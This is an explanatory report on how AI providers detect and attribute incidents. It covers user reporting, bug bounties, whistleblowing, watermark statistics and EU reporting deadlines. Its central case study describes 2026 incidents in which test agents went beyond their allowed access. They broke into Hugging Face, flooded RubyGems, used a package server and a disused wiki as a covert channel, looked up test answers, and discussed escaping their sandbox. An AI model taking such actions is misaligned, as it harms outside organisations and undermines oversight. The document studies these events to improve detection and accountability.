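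*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI problems and draws on consultations with 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. Several developers also wanted a better way to identify the session, ideally an automatically generated link that would take an employee straight to the right log.

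The company then triages the reports, sorting them by urgency and sending each to the right team. OpenAI described its content moderation in 2024 as a mix of automated and human review that responds to both outside reports and the company's own detection. An authorised reviewer could open the pensioner's chat, compare it with her daughter's account and check whether a safeguard had flagged it. The daughter can see only the chat itself. If her mother used another company's health app, the two companies would have to match their records first.

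The reviewer should also stop the automatic deletion of the log and ask the daughter for evidence of the harm, such as a hospital letter, because no log will contain it. The reviewer can then close the case, ask engineers to fix a safeguard, or pass the case to whoever decides whether it is a serious incident.

The person who files a report may hear nothing back. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. The next day they used OpenAI's form to report the 20 most harmful responses, one at a time. Nineteen got no response, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*. This was a small test with staged conversations, and somebody at OpenAI may have read the reports without replying. But if the daughter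 gets no reply, she won't know that the company needs the hospital letter.

### Why people don't report

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised (from hazard to harm), whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Several of these affect whether a provider hears about an incident.

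Who receives reports matters because people tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. With AI, the retailer's equivalent is often a downstream provider. If the pensioner used a small company's health app, her daughter would most likely write to that company, and the model's provider would learn of the case only if the company passed it on.

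A downstream company may not pass a complaint on to the model provider, because it fears a lawsuit or treats the complaint as a fault in its own app. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply yet. In the meantime, a model provider could use its contracts to require business customers to report deaths and serious injuries within a few days and to save the relevant request numbers. Such a clause would be hard to enforce, because the provider would have to learn of an unreported incident from another source. It would still give honest customers a clear instruction and somebody to contact.

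Anonymity can encourage people who fear retaliation to report, although Wei and Heim note that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports, including Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities. Staff can't ask an anonymous reporter for missing details. A session identifier would help here too, but the provider could use it to trace the reporter's account.

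Legal protection also affects whether people report problems. In the United States, aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, so legal protection isn't enough if an industry doesn't want to take part. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, so a downstream provider may hesitate to send it evidence that could later be used against the provider.

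Compulsory reporting overcomes some of this reluctance, but companies look for gaps in the rules. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and according to a study that Wei and Heim cite, companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Companies could make similar use of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, particularly by disputing what counts as an indirect contribution.

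### What the five companies offer

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so outsiders couldn't see what would happen to a report. The companies may still have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating a case and staff on call.

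Still, some of these companies offer several ways to contact them. Anthropic has a report button in its products and an email address for user safety, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* gives a separate address for European users. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, the company accepts reports about shared chats from people without an account. Google sends researchers who find illegal content to a separate legal form. As signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have promised to tell people where to report, but Meta has not.

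Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Since March 2026, OpenAI (2026) has had a public bounty for safety problems alongside its older one for security. The safety bounty covers attacks such as a web page with hidden instructions that make somebody's AI agent leak their data. An attack of this kind must work at least half the time to qualify. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

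The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI has a private programme for biology. In 2026, it raised that programme's reward for a "universal" jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's bounty for model safety is by invitation only, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Such exclusions are common. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, though only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked one. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common problems.

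| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden or hostile instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

Under these policies, companies are most open to reports of problems that threaten their systems or property, and least open to reports of what a chatbot tells its own user. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense for a security team, but users can be harmed through their own sessions, as the pensioner was.

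Bounties are a poor way to find out about incidents because they reward people for finding flaws they can demonstrate repeatedly, while a serious incident may happen only once. Meta excludes problems that researchers can't consistently reproduce, and OpenAI's policy notes that some problems can't be fixed directly. These are good reasons not to pay for every bad answer, but companies can still accept such reports without paying for them.

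### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. People with a professional connection to a model provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, according to *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026). They can also upload documents through a secure inbox. For example, a member of a provider's legal team could use the tool if police records showed that the model had contributed to a poisoning and managers refused to tell the authorities.

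The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture inside companies include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year, publishing that policy and not retaliating against people who go to the authorities. Signatories can instead choose other ways to encourage people to speak up. Whistleblowers can only report incidents they know about, so whistleblowing is better at exposing concealment than at discovering harm the company has missed.

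### Reporting a flaw once

Outside researchers mostly report flaws, which may not have hurt anybody yet, but their reports can still help a provider discover an incident. For example, if a researcher finds a wording that gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the provider can search its stored prompts for similar wording and check whether anyone has already received that advice.

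The same wording may also work on other companies' models. In 2025, Longpre and 33 other experts proposed a system for this situation in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, according to the Knight Institute. MIT News lists three measures: standard flaw reports, support from large AI companies for outside researchers who report flaws, and a way to share flaws between providers. The standard report comes with good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how a coordination centre could use tags to pass reports on. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model.

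FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the software directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing it may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six required fields and up to 30 in all, then chooses which developers, security agencies and incident databases should get the report.

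Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demo at its release in July 2026 and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI also doesn't produce reports in the AI Office's format. All five companies except xAI already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The agreement covers threats to national security and public safety, so it probably doesn't cover bad advice about heart pills. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how the companies use it.

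Researchers also need some assurance that a company won't sue them for testing its model. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67% of those that mention AI problems contain such a promise, compared with 18% of the others. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, has drafted a standard promise for AI research. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also says that most existing channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad confidentiality agreements, which could stop a researcher from warning other affected companies.

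### Research papers

Signatories promise to review research papers, among other outside sources. A good paper may include the model version, the prompts and how often an attack worked, which is much more detail than a news report usually contains. A provider can then search its logs for the same prompts. In 2026, outside researchers also helped trace a group of intruding agents to OpenAI.

Most papers describe experiments, though, so they are better evidence of flaws than of incidents. Piao and colleagues compared academic work on AI security with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The academic work concentrated on technical attacks, while most incidents involved harmful content. Medical journals could fill part of this gap. A case report by the pensioner's cardiologist might include her diagnosis, the advice she followed and the dates.

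Papers are also slow to appear. Longpre and colleagues consulted their experts between June and August 2025, and their paper came out in June 2026. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days and first learned of an incident from a paper with a similar delay, the logs would have been gone for many months. Researchers can avoid this by telling the provider before they publish, but they don't always get much of a response. Piao and colleagues cite a team that reported a hidden-text attack on several commercial language systems. The team received little response and found that most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

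### Too few reports, and too many

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents people report, but there are signs that it is low. Many of the researchers that Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, so members of the public are even less likely to. Those who do know may give up, since, according to Zhu and colleagues, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

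Easier reporting will also bring in more weak reports. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood a reporting system. AI makes such reports easy to write, and some companies now require researchers to say when they have used it.

The number of user reports may be manageable. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users filed a report each day, OpenAI would receive 8,000 a day. If each reviewer read 200 a day, 40 people could read them all, far fewer than the 2,500 a provider might need to review false alarms from its classifiers. People who file reports may also know about harm that a classifier can't detect.

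A provider could review reports of actual harm first and ask for details it can check, such as a date or a session identifier. Software could group reports with similar meanings, but a reviewer should still check how many people each group involves. Similar reports about a jailbreak may all describe one flaw, but ten about a wrong dose may come from ten patients.

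## How the agent intrusions of 2026 were discovered

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' systems without anybody asking them to. These events are a good test of the methods for finding incidents, because many of the dates are public and both companies kept detailed records of what their agents did. At Hugging Face, on a German wiki and at RubyGems, outsiders noticed the damage first. It then took between a few days and four months for the damage to be publicly linked to OpenAI.

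| Where | Date of the event | First detection | Link to the provider | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July, by Hugging Face's own monitoring | 20 July, by OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Matching credentials, a server name and a shared account |
| DseWiki, a disused German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | 2 June, by a moderator who saw spam | 4 September, by outside researchers; OpenAI reportedly knew weeks earlier | The agents' names and server logs, then OpenAI's confirmation |
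| RubyGems | From 11 May | 11 May, by a security company's scanner | About 12 September, by outside researchers | "oai" in names, and habits shared with the wiki agents |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | By September, apparently by OpenAI | By September, when OpenAI told the authorities | Apparently OpenAI's own records |
| A system that Claude broke into during a test | January | August, by Anthropic | August, by Anthropic | Anthropic's stored transcripts |

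### OpenAI's early alerts

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents taking it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they used an internal server that supplied software packages as a message board, and some looked for the test's answers on outside websites. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in an independent review, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

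OpenAI had already had several chances to notice the problem. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
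- On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had made the package server unavailable, a second alert led responders to signs that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The alerts worked reasonably well, but different people at OpenAI each knew only part of what had happened. On 27 June, the responders found the message board but didn't treat it as a reason to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered that agents were communicating.

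### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

Hugging Face discovered the break-in without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses a language model to sort its security signals and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know which model the system used. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

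Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. The notice doesn't name the providers of the commercial models. Such requests may come from a victim, so a provider that blocks them without following up could miss a lead.

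On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received a separate alert about unusual activity involving credentials for its package server. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day, but at first they had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

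OpenAI's responders found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These three matches made it very likely that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

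By 17 July, OpenAI had read the news, contacted the victim and held records of two relevant alerts, but it had not connected them. This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because Hugging Face's public notice gave no server or account names that OpenAI could search for, and many other groups could have been responsible. But the notice described a swarm of autonomous agents, and OpenAI had found its own agents misusing a server less than two weeks earlier. It could have searched its agents' records for any contact with Hugging Face that weekend. If Hugging Face had privately sent the server name to the large AI providers on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised it even sooner.

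The discovery was also partly luck. The activity that triggered the 19 July alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert, and the connection would probably have depended on Hugging Face tracing the server name.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had studied this incident and made the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident is an easy test.

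An earlier alert would not have been enough if the staff had again decided to let the test continue. A new rule may therefore matter more than earlier alerts. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### The disused wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers began searching the open web for traces of other AI agents. They published their findings at collusion.wiki on 4 September. The software developer Simon Willison summarised their report in a blog post, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

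Agents had started posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers, on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, apparently to share answers to timed research tasks. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

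The German wiki's moderator noticed the edits within ten days, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. A person cleaning up spam has little reason to contact an AI company, so no outsider publicly connected the edits with one for three months.

The researchers found DseWiki after asking a language model, Kimi K3, which kinds of website an agent might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis. They also rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. None of this required access to OpenAI's records, so OpenAI or any other provider could have run the same search.

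There were several reasons to suspect OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. According to tbreak, about half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came through Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses, and that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the edits began.

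The names are weak evidence on their own, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a wiki. The link to Azure is also weak, because Azure has many other customers. The employees' visits are harder to explain, since almost nobody had touched the site for ten years. Together, this evidence justified asking OpenAI.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company's reason was that the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This implies that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the researchers published. Reuters, in an article that Willison quotes, cited anonymous sources who said that officials had known for weeks and that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its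 legal team had discouraged the investigation.

The researchers made the incident public, but OpenAI probably already knew about it and may have found it in its own records. If so, this case is better evidence that outsiders can expose an incident a provider has kept quiet than that they can alert a provider to one it doesn't know about.

The OECD's incident monitor added nothing useful. Its two entries are both dated 4 September, the day the researchers published. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. A provider that looked for duplicates by comparing the dates of events, which is normally sensible, would have counted two incidents and connected neither with 2026.

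Other people soon joined the search. Fortune (2026) reported that agents seemingly built by OpenAI had reached 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding more sites besides the German wiki. These attributions were inferences, and OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki incident doesn't prove them.

### The RubyGems flood

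The security company Mend noticed the RubyGems attack almost immediately. Its scanner flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May, according to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Within 24 hours, thousands of accounts had uploaded tens of thousands of packages, and RubyGems had to stop new users from signing up. Many of the packages contacted UK government websites. Mend was promoting its own product in this account, but on 12 May a member of the RubyGems security team also announced a major attack.

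Four months later, three of the four wiki researchers became the first to publicly connect the flood with OpenAI, in a second report at rubyhack.ai. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) sets out their evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or made-up email address. The packages used similar methods to fetch files like those the wiki agents had looked for, and their code looked as if a language model had written it.

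Some of the names had been public for two months. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, published entries for "oaifetchgemugkejy" (OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026)) and "chatoaitestgit1778552630" (OSV's *MAL-2026-7573* (2026)) on 7 July. The digits at the end of the second name look like a Unix timestamp, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970, for 02:23 UTC on 12 May 2026, in the middle of the flood.

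OpenAI could have found both packages in July by searching new malware entries for its own initials. The names alone would not have shown that its agents were involved, because a criminal might also use "oai" to attract developers who work with OpenAI's products. But OpenAI could then have searched its agents' records for the exact names, and a match would have been very good evidence.

Outsiders had no such records, so they had to compare the agents' behavior. Willison finds the similarity with the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The signs of model-written code are weaker evidence, because they don't show which company's model wrote the code.

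When the second report came out, OpenAI's role at RubyGems was still an inference. The researchers reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison suggests that OpenAI either had failed to find the attack in its logs or had found it and kept quiet. The agents may also have belonged to someone else, though this seems fairly unlikely given how many details match. It was unclear whether the packages' attempts to steal access keys had succeeded.

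### OpenAI's search of its own records

According to Malwarebytes (2026), OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, contradicts this. It describes how, on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they had found online, to create a repository there.

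Many more cases followed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure rules, on 17 September. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) and other outlets reported this figure at the start of October.

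The notices came from a review of about 50 petabytes of records, enough space for a billion chatbot answers a day for 85 years at 1.6 kilobytes each. Agents' records are much bulkier than chats because they can include the result of every command. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), AI systems first pick out possible cases, which human investigators then examine. The review used roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced AI processors and cost more than $500,000 a day.

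A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private data, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public. The count of 100 organisations is therefore not a count of confirmed intrusions, let alone serious incidents. OpenAI had found no other break-in as large or severe as the one at Hugging Face, but it was still searching and expected to notify more organisations.

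Some of the people notified learned of the intrusions months after they happened. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The Australian authorities heard about it in September.

OpenAI could search that far back only because it still had the records. If it had kept them for 30 days, as it normally does with API logs, its oldest records on 26 September would have been from 27 August, and it would have had no records of the incidents involving the Medicare portal, the wiki or Hugging Face. It also helped that OpenAI had learned what to search for from the Hugging Face case.

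The independent review of the Hugging Face incident could not have replaced this search. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them access to data from only one week of the operation, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) that cites The New York Times. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in its report. The review is useful evidence about how the agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody should have expected it to find a German wiki that agents had used in May and June.

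### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic learned of the four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems from searches of its own transcripts, not from victims or outside researchers. It found the January case only while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had relevant records that their first searches had missed. The reviewer's request for transcripts helped Anthropic by making the company check which ones it had. Before announcing that a search found nothing more, a provider could routinely ask someone who didn't design the search to list every place where the company's agents run and check that the search covered each one.

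Anthropic reported four cases, while OpenAI sent more than 100 notices. Anthropic was counting serious break-ins, but OpenAI's notices included cases in which it wasn't sure that anything private was involved, so the totals don't show whose agents behaved worse.

### Methods with no reported role

No public account credits a watermark with identifying any of these agents. OpenAI only started watermarking ChatGPT's text in October, after all of these events, and an agent's commands rarely carry a readable watermark anyway.

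The wiki might have been an exception. If a green-list watermark raised the share of green tokens from 25% to 35%, a single 50-token post would have a z-score of about 1.6, which could easily occur by chance. Testing 100 such posts together would give a z-score of about 16. The agents left thousands of posts, so even a weak watermark could have identified the posts as OpenAI's. However, the provider would have to watermark models still in training, and the detector would have to ignore the many links and answers that the agents copied from one another.

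Signed metadata, user report forms and bug bounties played no reported role. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack, but the two companies made the connection themselves. If the agents' requests had carried agent identifiers, the researchers could have avoided months of guesswork.

### How customer misuse differs

All of these agents were working for the company that built their model, so no customer controlled the records. If an agent run by a customer with a zero data retention agreement had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI might have had no transcript to compare with Hugging Face's evidence.

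The agents in the Hugging Face case also ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reports that its normal safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work, and that in early experiments an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. With the instructions and software from OpenAI's products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell by more than 99%. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that ordinary customers' agents would behave like this less often, and that the logs would be more likely to contain a warning when they did.

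A human criminal would also be harder to trace than these agents. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the software that graded their work. The agents put the company's initials in package names and left thousands of messages on a public wiki. A criminal who wanted to hide could remove the initials, use a stolen account or switch to an open-weight model.

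The victims were also unusually well placed to detect or investigate an intrusion. Hugging Face is an AI company that could investigate 17,000 events with its own agents. A wiki keeps a public history of its edits, and security companies constantly scan RubyGems. If an agent copied a dentist's patient files, the dentist would probably have none of these advantages and might never notice.

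## From a suspicion to a reportable incident

If a dentist never notices that an AI agent copied patient files, nobody will report it. In other cases, a provider has several clues that prove little individually, such as a positive watermark test, a detective's hunch and a log entry from roughly the right day. The provider then has to decide how likely it is that its model was involved, and whether that is enough to start the legal deadline for reporting.

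### What a detection adds

This example uses invented numbers. Police have a threatening letter and suspect that a chatbot wrote it. Based on what police have told it, the provider thinks there is a 30% chance that its model wrote the letter. The provider's watermark detector catches 80% of the texts its model writes and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others.

In 1,000 cases like this one, the model would have written the letter in 300, and the detector would flag 240 of those. It would also flag an average of 0.7 of the other 700. If the detector flags the letter, the chance that the model wrote it is therefore 240 / 240.7, or about 99.7%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 8%, because the unflagged letters would include 60 by the model and 699.3 others.

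This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / (P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not M) × P(not M))

M means that the model wrote the text, D means that the detector flagged it, and the vertical bar means "given". P(M) is the provider's estimate of the probability of M before the test.

That estimate strongly affects how much a detection tells the provider. Suppose the provider has no tip from the police and scans an archive of ten million texts, of which its model wrote one in 100,000. The detector would find 80 of the model's 100 texts and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so a flagged text would have only a 0.8% chance of being the model's.

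| Chance before the test | After a detection | After no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 97.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.0002% |

The 5% row might describe a case in which the police mention only "an AI chatbot". A detection would still be convincing in that case if the assumed error rates are right. If the detector actually flags 1% of other texts, the 99.7% falls to 97% and the 0.8% falls to 0.08%. The false positive rate can be much higher for code. One detector that Dao and colleagues tested wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code. With a false positive rate of 35%, a detection would raise a starting probability of 30% to only about 50%, even if the detector still flagged 80% of the model's own code.

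The provider can add a second clue in the same way, using the result of the first as its starting point. Suppose it also searches its stored outputs for the flagged texts from the archive, and the search finds 90% of the model's texts and wrongly matches 1% of others. If a flagged text also matches a stored output, the probability that the model wrote it rises from 0.8% to about 42%.

This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A document full of standard legal phrases might produce false positives on both, because repeated phrases can distort a watermark test's result and the same phrases will appear in many of the model's answers. The provider would then be treating one coincidence as two separate pieces of evidence.

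### Involvement and causation

The 99.7% only concerns who wrote the letter. Suppose the text is a guide to a dangerous home remedy, and the provider thinks there is a 60% chance that the patient followed this guide rather than another one. Then the chance that its model contributed to the poisoning is about 60%, however good the watermark test was. To be more certain, the provider needs to know what the patient read and did.

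The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms. If a blogger shortened the guide and the patient read only the blog, the model could still have contributed indirectly to the poisoning. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to put resources into each incident according to its severity and "the degree of involvement of their model". This suggests that even a slight contribution calls for some investigation, though a smaller one.

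The model must still have a causal link to the incident, or providers would have to report every crime by anyone who uses a chatbot. If a poisoner asked a chatbot for birthday party ideas a week before killing someone, the answer had nothing to do with the death. The case is harder if the chatbot told the poisoner a lethal dose that is also printed on the bottle. The poisoner could have found the dose without the chatbot, but may not have read the label. A cautious provider would report the death and explain why its model's role may have been small.

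The only official guidance on this is the European Commission's draft for high-risk systems, which concerns a different duty. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft covers malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to one of the harms in the Act. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a violation of fundamental rights is reportable under the draft only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. The draft's examples include credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. If the AI Office applied the same standard to model providers, thousands of abusive Grok images would probably qualify, but the fake photograph of the doctor's arrest might not.

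### Open-weight, stolen and imitated models

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the provider has no logs and probably no watermark, but the computer may hold better evidence. Police can hash the model's files and compare the result with the hash of the published version. A match identifies the model exactly, but a fine-tuned copy (one that has been trained further) won't match. If the prompts have survived, investigators can also rerun them and see whether the model produces similar output. This is weaker evidence, because the model chooses its words partly at random and another model might produce something similar.

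Fine-tuning also makes it less clear who should report. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, a company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The original developer and the modifying company might then each think the other should report. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home is unlikely to have a reporting duty under Article 55.

A stolen model presents much the same problems as an open-weight model, because the company has no logs of how the copy is used. But the theft can itself be a reportable incident. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes "(self-)exfiltration", in which an intruder or the model itself copies the model's parameters out of secure storage. If the company notices the theft, it should tell the AI Office long before anybody uses the copy in a crime.

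A model trained on another model's answers can pick up the original's style, its typical mistakes and sometimes its name. If enough of those answers were watermarked, it can also learn to reproduce part of the watermark. Investigators who rely on these signs could therefore blame the wrong company. The original model's provider can check its logs for the suspect text, but failing to find it proves little if the logs from that period have been deleted.

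### Several models and planted evidence

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) note that the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two models. OpenAI had developed both, so it could investigate them together.

Reconstructing an incident would be much harder if the models came from different companies. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model to choose the victims, a second company's to write the scripts and a third's to translate the phishing emails. All three might have contributed indirectly, but each provider would see only part of the plan, and the translation request might look harmless. Each would have to report what it knew, and the AI Office could match the reports by victim and date.

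Planted evidence weakens even a reliable test, because it gives text the model didn't write the features of text it did. In the example of the threatening letter, suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody forged the watermark if the model didn't write the letter. A detection then raises the probability that the model wrote it from 30% to only 94%. If the sender has a grudge against the provider and the chance of forgery is 20%, a detection raises that probability to only 63%.

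A provider should ask how hard each clue would be to fake. Anyone can put "oai" in the name of a software package, and a thief can use a stolen access key. Inserting a record dated before the attack into a provider's logs is much harder. A criminal can get a genuine watermark and log entry by asking the model to repeat a pasted script, but the stored prompt will show that the model didn't write the script.

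GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that governments require more reliable methods of attributing agents' actions. Like agent identifiers, these methods would mainly help when the operator cooperates.

### Two, five, ten or fifteen days

The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" sets no number of days, but signatories to the Code have agreed to exact deadlines for the initial report, except in exceptional circumstances:

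| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because the attack may still be spreading.

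The deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not from the day of the harm. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in ended on 13 July and OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, so the five-day deadline gave it until 25 July to report. If the five days had run from the break-in, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

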